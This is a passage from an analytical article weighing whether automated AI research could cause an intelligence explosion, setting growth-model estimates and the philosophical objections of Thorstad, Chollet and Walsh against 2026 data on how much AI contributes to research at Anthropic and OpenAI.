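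Software is the most likely source of a sudden explosion, because a company can put an improved model to work on research almost as soon as it exists. But the fastest kinds of software self-improvement may bring only limited gains. AI agents run inside a *scaffold*, a program that gives the model tools and instructions, and an agent could rewrite its own scaffold in seconds. Ord expects that the agent would soon run out of useful changes if the model stayed the same. Larger improvements tend to require training a new model, which takes longer.

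The slower loops matter because they add to the faster ones. Cunningham and colleagues show that AI progress can keep accelerating if the combined strength of three effects exceeds 1:

- AI improves algorithms, which improve AI. In the simple growth equation, the strength of this effect is r.
- AI raises output, which pays for more data and computing power to train AI.
- AI raises output, which pays for more computing power to run AI researchers and their experiments.

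If r is 0.75, progress from automated research fades when it relies on software alone. If the two economic effects added 0.2 and 0.1, the total would be 1.05 and progress would speed up. The acceleration would be slow, because much of it would depend on building new data centres and chip factories. It might take decades to reach the point where years of progress happen in months, and the process could run out of land, electricity or public support before then.

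One of the economic effects doesn't need AI to do research. If better AI earns enough money to pay for larger training runs, those runs produce better AI, which earns more money. This is already happening at the scale of a single company. It can be the main reason AI progress speeds up while human researchers still do most of the thinking, so an acceleration doesn't always mean that AI has begun to improve itself.

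### Would an explosion reach the rest of society?

To keep a software loop going, AI has to be good at AI research, but it could be bad at almost everything else. Chalmers made a version of this point in 2010, when he considered whether the argument for an explosion could do without the idea of general intelligence. He replaced it with two abilities. The first, perhaps programming, is self-improving, meaning that a system with more of it is better at creating systems with still more of it. The second is an ability people care about, such as doing science or bringing about world peace. The argument then predicts an explosion in the second ability only if it rises along with the first. Chalmers found such a connection more plausible for science than for happiness.

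In Cunningham and colleagues' model, narrow and broad capabilities differ in the same way, because only the narrow ones feed back into research. Better algorithms can improve both, but they may improve the broad ones less and less, for instance because there is too little data about how people do their jobs.

Software efficiency could improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness in ordinary work grows more and more slowly. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency takes 13% less time than the one before, as when r is 1.5, but adds 20% less usefulness. Usefulness then rises about 8% more slowly with each doubling (0.80 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 0.92), and all the later doublings together add only four times as much usefulness as the first. A company could go through an intelligence explosion in this sense while its customers noticed modest improvements that were getting smaller.

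AI research also involves different tasks, and AI may be able to speed up only some of them. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses half the computation, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in that process, efficiency would only double. Other tasks have little room for improvement. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI progress to come in *growth spurts* for reasons like these. Progress could meet the mathematical condition for self-sustaining acceleration during a spurt, then stall when it was limited by the tasks AI couldn't improve.

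A narrow explosion therefore need not cause a socio-political transition on its own, though AI that became extraordinarily good at mathematics and programming would change some industries and create serious security risks. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely than a broad one in the near term, which fits the uneven abilities of models in late 2026.

Such an explosion might not stay narrow for long. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI trying only to improve its benchmark scores could discover a way to learn from very few examples while in use. The same method might let it learn an accountant's or a nurse manager's job. It would be rash to assume that millions of AI researchers looking for better algorithms would never find such a method.

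But they would have to test it, and some tests are slow. An AI researcher can find out within hours whether a new algorithm trains a small model with less compute. A company might have to employ a model for six months to find out whether six months of feedback makes it a better employee. Simulated workplaces could shorten the wait if they were realistic enough. Otherwise, each round of the research needed to turn narrow ability into broad ability would take a long time, however fast the researchers could think.

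## What are the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion?

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, has made the fullest academic case against an intelligence explosion. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024), he accepts for the sake of argument that machines can be generally intelligent and may approach human ability. He disputes the next step, a long period of accelerating growth that leaves machines many times more intelligent than people.

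Thorstad considers the prediction of an intelligence explosion an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because growth that looks explosive usually slows down. In 1960, researchers fitted a hyperbola to world population and projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. Population growth slowed instead, and near the end of 2026 there are a little over eight billion people.

How much evidence is needed to support the claim of an intelligence explosion depends on what counts as one. In the comments on *Summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum digest of the paper, a reader asked why growth would have to last longer than a few days. Thorstad replied that a short acceleration would resemble population growth since 1800, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish weak and strong versions of the hypothesis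 and argue that the weak one is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying. In *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad called the weak version "an entirely different claim" and accused its defenders of backing away from what people used to say.

Chan and colleagues' definition falls between the two, because a burst that fits years of progress into months would meet it even if growth then stopped. Some of Thorstad's arguments are much stronger against decades of accelerating growth than against such a burst.

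### Harder ideas

Thorstad argues that discoveries get harder to make as a field advances, just as fish get harder to catch once the easy ones are gone. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Chip companies kept Moore's law going between 1971 and 2014 only by putting far more people and money into it, because the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold. Thorstad argues that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the subject itself is difficult no matter who studies it.

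Models of an intelligence explosion already allow for this. In the growth equation, harder ideas slow progress only if difficulty outpaces the growing AI workforce, which happens when the returns to research effort, r, are below 1. Thorstad's own example shows how far above 1 they can be. Doubling every two years for 43 years amounts to about 21.5 doublings of the number of transistors on a chip. An eighteen-fold increase in research effort amounts to about 4.2 doublings. So

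r ≈ 21.5 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 5

If every doubling of transistors had also doubled the number of chip researchers, progress would have sped up enormously, even though each researcher achieved less and less. The number of researchers didn't grow this way, because chips could not do research. Drug research also lacks this feedback loop, since medicines can't do research.

Falling research productivity is therefore compatible with an explosion, but AI software may have much lower returns than chips. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI estimates from recent data that each doubling of research effort produces about 1.07 doublings of software efficiency, with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The threshold of 1 is well inside that range.

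The returns also depend on how much extra AI researchers contribute. In the comments on *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini imagined copying Ava, a talented engineer. He pointed out that copies can retrain and have new ideas, whereas a company that keeps hiring people has to accept less and less talented ones. A critic objected that a company staffed only by Avas would share all her blind spots, and that science needs people who disagree.

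Both effects are plausible, and the balance between them could determine whether progress speeds up or slows down. In the earlier example of an accelerating loop, λ (how much extra researchers help) was 0.6 and r was 1.5. If near-identical researchers duplicate so much of each other's work that λ is only 0.3, r falls to 0.75 and progress slows down. Nobody has staffed a whole field with copies of a few minds, so we don't know which value of λ is closer to the truth.

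### One slow step

A single step that nobody can speed up can also stall growth. In Thorstad's example, nine tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and the rest stays as slow as before, so the algorithm runs only ten times faster. An explosion would have to overcome every major bottleneck of this kind, including the time it takes to build factories and power stations.

More researchers may not help if none of them can do the step that matters. Tadepalli's example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. The standard growth equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. The computer scientist Toby Walsh makes a version of this point about speed in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Adapting an idea of Vinge's, he argues that a dog that thinks faster is still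 unlikely to play chess.

Tadepalli distinguishes *capability*, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from *efficiency*, how much research a given amount of computing power produces on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do eventually hold up research, while improving capability alone spreads the same chips over more and more tasks. An explosion needs both to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

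In this model, an explosion is possible even though AI never takes over every research task, provided that the human share of the work shrinks quickly enough. The limit is looser than in Thorstad's algorithm because people can move to the tasks that AI can't do. Suppose that AI does 90% of the tasks and that its labour is unlimited. Research output could rise about 370-fold with Tadepalli's estimate of how well one research task can substitute for another (an elasticity of 0.61), or about 27-fold with the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. If λ is 0.6, AI progress would become about 35 times faster in the first case and seven times faster in the second. A bottleneck that leaves people with a tenth of the tasks might or might not prevent an explosion, depending on the elasticity, which economists find hard to estimate.

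Acceleration sustains itself in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, and efficiency is the tighter constraint in 80% of them. But self-sustaining acceleration doesn't necessarily squeeze years of progress into months. With returns of 1.07, long-run progress would get only about 5% faster each time total research doubled, so it would take about 51 doublings to become twelve times as fast. The early spread of automation could give a larger boost. However, the model leaves out the computing power that companies need for training and experiments, which may be the tightest bottleneck because moving people to other tasks doesn't make a training run finish sooner.

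### Large inputs and small gains

Thorstad's most distinctive argument is that huge increases in computing power have produced only modest improvements in performance. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In all five, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved roughly linearly. If intelligence had instead grown as fast as the number of transistors on a chip, which rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad thinks anyone who believes they did should explain what that means.

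But progress that follows a straight line can still be large. If a chess program gains 50 Elo points a year, its odds of beating a given opponent grow by a third every year, and Ord considers it unclear whether the linear or the exponential description is better. Capability on Epoch's index has also risen in a straight line, yet few people would call the progress since GPT-4 small.

The same point counts against people who predict an explosion. Walsh notes that exponential growth in intelligence becomes linear if we measure intelligence on a logarithmic scale. We therefore can't conclude much from a series of machines that are each 10% more intelligent than the last until somebody justifies the scale. Ord shows that switching to a logarithmic scale can change whether growth is faster than exponential, but not whether it reaches infinity on a definite date.

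Time is a better measure because it doesn't depend on how we score intelligence. Three years of progress in three months is a twelvefold speed-up whether we call the improvement ten points or a factor of ten. The hard part is estimating how long the improvement would otherwise have taken.

Thorstad is still right that each step seems to require multiplying the inputs, so self-improving AI would have to multiply them faster and faster. Whether it can depends on r. The argument from small gains therefore adds little to the argument from harder ideas, except as a reason not to equate a millionfold increase in computing power with a millionfold increase in intelligence.

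### Are the arguments for an explosion any better?

An intelligence explosion may be unlikely because nobody has given a good reason to expect one. Thorstad argues this in response to the two philosophers who defended the idea most carefully.

Chalmers's argument depends on the proportionality thesis, that more intelligent machines are proportionately better at designing intelligent machines. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, yet he designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when the easy ideas were still available, so we can't infer from it what happens in the fiftieth generation of machines. Turing was also exceptional at designing computers, and some of his contemporaries may have been more intelligent without designing one.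 Both objections seem correct, and they leave the thesis with little support.

Bostrom gave more reasons to expect an intelligence explosion, mostly reasons why recalcitrance, the difficulty of making AI smarter, would stay low. Thorstad accepts that developers could tidy up the first brain emulation, train AI on more text or buy more hardware, but sees no reason to think these would add up to superintelligence. Bostrom also suggested that a single clever insight might be enough, and that AI might begin to apply general reasoning to its own design. Thorstad thinks both suggestions only restate the hope that an explosion will happen.

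Bostrom also argued from history, supposing that computer capacity had doubled every 18 months with roughly constant research effort. That would mean recalcitrance had fallen as fast as capacity had risen. If AI then supplied research effort in proportion to its own capacity, that capacity would double in 7.5 months and become infinite after 18. Thorstad replies that effort was far from constant, since chip research needed eighteen times as much by 2014.

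This correction matters less than it seems to. Over ten doublings of capacity, recalcitrance falls about 1,000-fold under Bostrom's assumption and about 270-fold under the chip figures with the extra research effort included. The model reaches infinity in both cases. The better criticism is that Bostrom treated computing capacity as if it were intelligence.

Walsh also sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point, since it is only one region on a range that runs from cockroaches upwards. He is right about the range, but human-level AI would still matter because people currently do most of the thinking in AI research, and machines that could do the same work would greatly enlarge the workforce.

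Walsh also distinguishes being good at a task from being good at improving how one learns. Better speech recognition, for example, did not lead to better learning algorithms, and people find it much easier to learn a new skill than to raise their IQ. This described AI well when he wrote it in the mid-2010s. Ord mentions that AI has since found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, and has helped to write the code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. Improving a learning algorithm is now a task that AI can learn. But Walsh's distinction still matters, because AI can be good at writing code for an experiment and bad at deciding which experiment is worth running.

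### Can intelligence outgrow its surroundings?

In 2017, the AI researcher François Chollet published the essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) quotes much of the essay and answers it passage by passage.

Chollet argued that intelligence always depends on a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company don't learn to speak. Much of what people can do comes from books, tools and institutions that accumulated over thousands of years, so a better brain on its own would not achieve much more. He pointed out that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He also argued that because it takes a whole civilisation to build AI, no single AI could build a better one.

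Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees also depend on their surroundings, yet people are vastly more capable than chimpanzees. He argued that the differences among people are tiny compared with the possible differences between minds, so even John von Neumann's career doesn't show what a much better mind could do. Every mind needs some experience, but it may not need much time to get it. Yudkowsky's best example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. In three days, it surpassed everything people had discovered about Go over many centuries.

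AlphaGo Zero had an unusual advantage, though, because the rules of Go are exact. A computer could simulate millions of games and correctly determine the winner of each. Nobody has a comparable simulator for running a hospital. Chollet's argument is therefore a good reason to expect slower progress where AI has to learn from the real world, but it doesn't prove that an explosion is impossible.

His claim about civilisation is weaker, because an explosion would not require one machine to outdo everybody. Millions of AIs doing research and sharing tools, records and results would be something like a civilisation themselves.

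Chollet also observed that self-improving systems are common. Robots build better robots, empires use their armies to conquer the means to raise larger armies, and rich people invest their money to become richer. None of these grows without limit, because bottlenecks and opposing forces appear. He thought science followed the same pattern, and that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century.

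Yudkowsky answered that the world economy has grown exponentially despite such obstacles. This refutes Chollet's claim that no complex system in the real world can keep growing exponentially, but it falls well short of showing that an explosion is likely. An economy that grows by 3% a year is not exploding, because each doubling takes as long as the last. Chollet's examples show that a feedback loop is not enough to cause an explosion, but they don't show that every loop has to be slow. Yudkowsky pointed to nuclear weapons as an example of a fast one.

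The two also disagreed about whether brains limit AI research. Chollet thought they had never been a significant bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who could think a thousand times faster but had only ordinary computers for their experiments. He guessed that progress might become 50 times faster instead of a thousand. If that guess is right, a bottleneck could remove most of the gain from faster thinking without preventing an explosion.

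### Problems that are hard for any computer

Any machine has limits, and Walsh lists several, including the speed of light and the unpredictability of radioactive decay. He accepts that human intelligence may not be close to the limit, but sees little reason to assume the limit is far above it. Ord adds that a system might stop improving before reaching an ideal design because its size and complexity became too hard to manage. These arguments imply that an explosion would eventually end, but not that it would end early.

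Walsh's argument from *computational complexity* is more specific. For some problems, the number of steps needed grows so quickly with the problem's size that better computers barely help. If a problem with n parts takes 2^n steps, a computer twice as fast can handle only one more part in the same time. Other problems, such as determining whether a given program will ever stop running, are *undecidable*, which means that no program can solve every case.

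The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which AI refuted in October 2026, supported part of this argument. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. According to the hypothesis, the number of steps needed in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of variables. The number actually grows more slowly.

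The number of steps needed to solve a problem can grow more slowly than exponentially and still grow very fast. An imaginary method that took 2^√n steps for n variables would need about 3 billion steps for 1,000 variables, which is easy for a modern computer, but about 10^30 for 10,000 variables, which is not. If P equalled NP, the change would be much larger, because the steps needed for 3-SAT and thousands of other hard problems would grow only as some fixed power of n. Whether P equals NP remains an open question. Even if it does, mathematicians have proved that no program can solve undecidable problems.

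The refutation therefore weakens Walsh's argument only slightly. It removes one supposed limit and is a reason to be less confident about others that nobody has proved. The argument already had a larger weakness, which Walsh partly acknowledges. Complexity theory is mostly about worst cases, whereas AI relies on *heuristics*, methods that usually work well enough. Finding the best settings for a neural network is intractable in the worst case, but companies still train very good networks. Human researchers also face the same hard problems that AI systems would, so these problems don't show that AI couldn't make progress faster than people do.

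### Which objections would rule out an explosion?

The objections differ in what they would prove if they were correct. The last column of the table assumes that human-level AI arrives anyway.

| Objection | Effect on an intelligence explosion | Effect on a socio-political transition |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas get harder faster than the AI workforce grows | Rules out lasting acceleration from software alone | None |
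| Some essential research tasks stay beyond AI | Rules out lasting acceleration if people's share of the work stops shrinking | Little, unless the same tasks matter throughout the economy |
| Training, experiments and construction take a minimum time | Slows it, perhaps enough to prevent it | Slow construction could delay it |
| AI has to learn from its surroundings | Slows it where computers cannot simulate or check the work | Little, since human-level AI can already learn most jobs |
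| Intelligence has limits, and some problems are too hard | Caps it at an unknown level | None |
| Large increases in computing bring small gains | Unclear without knowing r | None |
| Chalmers and Bostrom argued badly | Removes reasons to expect it | None |

Even the objections in the first two rows would not exclude a brief explosion, because automation might begin with a very large jump in research effort. To rule out an explosion altogether, a sceptic would have to show both that the jump will be modest and that progress will slow down afterwards. Slow experiments could keep the jump modest by limiting how much the first wave of AI researchers can achieve. The combination of harder ideas and slow experiments seems to be the strongest argument against an explosion. It gives good reason to doubt that one will happen, but falls well short of proving that it won't.

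The objections are much stronger against the extreme version that Thorstad set out to criticise, in which growth keeps accelerating until machines are thousands of times more intelligent than people. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk about the philosophers' criticisms, similarly judges the most extreme scenarios highly improbable but rapid self-improvement credible.

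Thorstad points out that slower growth would give competitors time to catch up and everyone else time to respond, so a single AI system would be less likely to dominate the world. Slower growth would do little to protect jobs, however, because human-level AI would threaten them anyway. Walsh rejected the idea of a runaway explosion but still expected machines to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. He thought the effects might be less dramatic than optimists or pessimists predicted, but large enough in work and war that people should start planning for them.

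## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

In 2026, the leading AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their research AI does. These figures and older data on human researchers' productivity allow a first test of whether slow experiments and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas are holding back self-improving AI.

### How much of the research does AI do?

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues explain that "led" means AI completed the work with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic's own models provided the ratings behind this estimate, so its accuracy depends on how well they judged who led each piece of work. AI's share of the code that Anthropic approved was much larger, at over 80% in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025.

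OpenAI measured how often its agents finished research tasks without human help and published the results in November in *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures.

| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
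| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Both the success rates and the human times are estimates. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. A 46% success rate still leaves a lot for people to do. Agents would finish a project of five such tasks unaided only about 2% of the time, if success on each task were independent of the others.

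These shares don't measure how fast research is going. If the 26% of work that Claude led used to take 26% of the staff's time and now took none, the staff could get through their old workload 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The true speedup could be lower, because supervising AI takes time and some of what Claude did may be work that nobody would otherwise have done. It could also be higher, because AI helps with the other 74%.

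The share of code that AI writes is even harder to interpret. If researchers used to spend a fifth of their time writing code, and AI now writes 80% of it, they save 16% of their time and work about 1.2 times as fast. The amount of code is a little more informative. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa (2026) argues in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have made individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive.

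How much AI speeds up its own development by writing code depends on how well extra code can substitute for the other things research requires. If coding is a third of the work and the elasticity of substitution is 1, eight times as much code doubles research output (8^(1/3) = 2). If the elasticity is 0.5, output rises by only about 40%. Both calculations assume that the extra code is as useful as the old code, which seems generous.

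In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) said the company expected overall progress to speed up less than its measures of research activity, since AI research has many possible bottlenecks. It reported that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but that people still set the priorities and decided which results to pursue. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the company still described people as central in November, even though the researchers who used agents most were spending $23,000 a day on them.

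### Would fully automated research speed up?

Once AI did all the research, progress would speed up if the returns to research effort, r, were above 1 and fade if they were below it. In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers, counted as people who had published papers in each subfield. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9.

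Chan and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how quickly progress would accelerate. Averaged over the three subfields, λ (how much extra researchers help) is 1.40 and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) is 1.01. Each doubling of software efficiency then makes progress 2^(1.40 − 1.01) ≈ 1.31 times as fast, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, which is roughly the present pace, nine doublings take

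4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, progress is more than ten times as fast as it is today. The calculation leaves out any immediate jump from adding millions of AI researchers, which would make progress even faster. It also assumes that computing power, data and slow experiments never limit progress.

The average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, since λ is usually below 1. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. If λ is 0.6 instead and r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about three years and requires software to become a million times as efficient, instead of about 500 times. That would still be an intelligence explosion if software could improve that much, but there would be far more time for something to interrupt it.

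The estimates of r are also very uncertain. Their 90% intervals run from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so only one of the three excludes the possibility that progress would fade. Chan and colleagues give several reasons why the true value might lie outside the central range:

- Computing power grew rapidly during the years that the data cover. Some of the progress that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from larger computers, which would make r too high.
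- The estimates measure how efficiently companies train models, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs them. Returns could be different there.
- Most estimates leave out improvements made after the first stage of training, such as better tools for agents. Including them could raise r.
- A count of published authors misses people in neighbouring fields and anyone who doesn't publish. The bias could go either way, depending on how fast those groups grew.

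Better data may be an important source of AI progress that a count of authors misses. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of training method and public text collection from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models and methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same holds for the largest models, automated researchers would have to become good at improving data, and a clever new algorithm would contribute less than people tend to imagine.

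Cunningham and colleagues give a simpler way to estimate r. They show that when progress is steady, r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that research effort, counting both staff and computing power for experiments, has roughly tripled each year. The result then depends on how fast algorithms have improved, and estimates of that rate differ across the studies they collect.

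| Estimated yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | First stage of training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | First stage of training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | First stage of training | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All of development | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use the middle value, 1. The historical data are therefore consistent with either a fairly rapid acceleration or none, and better statistics on the same few years of progress probably won't show which is right. Companies could narrow the range considerably by publishing how much computing power they used for each model since 2024 and how they divide their research budgets among people, experiments and AI agents.

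### Do experiments need ever more computing power?

Even a high r would not help if a million AI researchers had to queue for the same computers. OpenAI spent about 90% of its research computing power on experiments in 2024 and 10% on the final training runs of its products. Cancelling the final runs would therefore have freed enough computing power for only about 11% more experiments.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to try to estimate how well additional researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power. In one of their two models, companies can replace computing power with researchers fairly easily, but in the other they hardly can.

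An imaginary company shows how the same data can support both. Over several years, the price of computing power relative to researchers' pay falls to a fifth of its original level, and the company responds by giving each researcher ten times as much computing power. In the first model, which counts raw computing power, the company looks very flexible because it bought far more of the input that became cheaper.

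But suppose that its largest training run also became ten times as big. The second model assumes that a useful experiment has to grow along with the largest runs, so each experiment now needs ten times as much computing power. Each unit of computing power is a fifth of the price, so an experiment costs twice as much relative to pay. Each researcher still runs as many experiments as before even though they are more expensive, which suggests that researchers can't do without them.

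A software-only intelligence explosion could happen in the first model but, based on the limited data available, is impossible in the second. More efficient algorithms don't remove the second model's bottleneck, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for the largest training runs by the same proportion.

It isn't clear which model is closer to the truth. The value of some improvements becomes clear only at large scale. The transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small gains in small runs. A researcher who had tested it only on small models might have dismissed it. But researchers already predict the results of large runs from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think that more research could improve those predictions.

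AI could also relieve the shortage by choosing better experiments. Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. The Claude models of 2025 made the better decision 50% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This improvement is useful if every experiment is expensive, though choosing better next steps within a project falls far short of producing a better research programme.

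How OpenAI allocates its computing power suggests that AI agents doing research are worth some of the computing power they need. In July 2026, the company reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. It could have used that computing power for experiments instead. A company held back only by a shortage of experiments would have had little reason to make this change, though the change doesn't show that agents can replace experiments.

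### Is the feedback loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Full automation is still some way off, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI's own contribution would keep progress speeding up if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing today. They multiply three factors that together make up the loop in which better AI improves research and better research improves AI.

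1. **From research to algorithms.** When research effort doubles, how many times does efficiency double? This is the return to research, which they set at 1.
2. **From capability to research.** When AI gains one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), by what proportion does research effort rise? They have almost no direct evidence for this.
3. **From algorithms to capability.** When algorithms become more efficient, how many ECI points does AI gain? Epoch's data give a factor of about 6.5, which means that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

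Acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. With the first and third factors fixed, the second has to exceed

1 ÷ (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

So each ECI point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. One point is a small step; according to Epoch AI, GPT-5.3 Codex scored about one point more than GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI had released eight weeks earlier. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a 15% gain per point would multiply research productivity by about seven every year.

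To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compared two Claude models that are 16 points apart. When Anthropic released the earlier one, in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), and the product is

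1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.6

For example, a 10% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.6 ECI points, which makes research about 5.5% more productive. That eventually leads to another 5.5% improvement in algorithms, then 3%, and so on. The gains shrink with each round, so the process can't keep accelerating without more people or chips. But the total improvement is still more than twice as large as it would have been without the loop. AI can therefore speed up progress considerably even when its contribution is too weak to sustain an acceleration.

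The estimate of 9% could be too high or too low. Staff surveys measure productivity poorly, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, each point would add only about 4%. Even an accurate figure for people's own tasks would overstate the gain in research as a whole, because research also depends on experiments.

However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and the gain per point has probably been rising. If the first eight points made researchers 1.3 times as productive and the next eight raised that to four times, the later points would have added about 15% each, just enough to reach the threshold.

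The threshold also depends on the return to research. It falls to 13% at a return of 1.2, the lowest of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, and to 8% at 1.9, the highest. The estimated 9% would already exceed that lower threshold. The two studies measure research effort differently, so their numbers aren't strictly interchangeable, but the result that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining relies on a return close to 1. That is the weakest part of an otherwise sensible calculation. The result still seems more likely to be right than wrong, mainly because the fourfold productivity gain is so generous.

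### The sudden fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

If AI were speeding up its own development, we might expect the pace of progress to change. In November 2026, OpenAI published what looks like evidence of such a change. Language models first learn to predict text, in a stage called *pretraining*. *Pretraining loss*, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before, so lower is better.

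OpenAI reported the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

The "seven times as fast" figure covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, so it doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. In the second stage, *reinforcement learning*, models practise tasks and learn from whether they succeed. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), who published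 Anthropic's own loss curve in December, also stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning.

During the slow period, OpenAI may therefore have been making progress in ways that did not lower the loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, even though GPT-5.2 was far more capable. The fall began with GPT-5.3.

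One explanation for the sudden fall requires no help from AI. The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. When it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated human research all at once, then quickly train larger models with computing power it had been unable to use well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March as the result of two years of research. On this account, loss fell steeply because OpenAI was catching up. Averaged over the two slow years and the nine months after them, loss fell by about 0.06 a year, less than three times the earlier rate.

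The measurement may also be part of the explanation. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges its sample of unseen text is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can affect the loss if nobody corrects for it. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the whole pattern. A change in tokenization in 2024 could make the slow period look slower than it was, but it would not explain a steep fall that began in 2026.

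If pretraining had made AI's overall ability grow much faster, other measures should show it too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found rapid progress in the skills that matter for AI research, but also that those skills are getting harder to measure. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that neither the ECI nor METR's own capability measure breaks its trend as OpenAI's loss does. METR hypothesizes that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer outputs.

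AI probably contributed to the fall in loss, since OpenAI's researchers were using it heavily by then. But gw's explanation accounts for the timing with events that would have mattered even if AI agents had written no code. The loss data are therefore good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI caused the improvement.

### What do AI researchers think?

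People who build AI can see things that outsiders can't, so their opinions are useful even where there is little published data. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four used to. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits.

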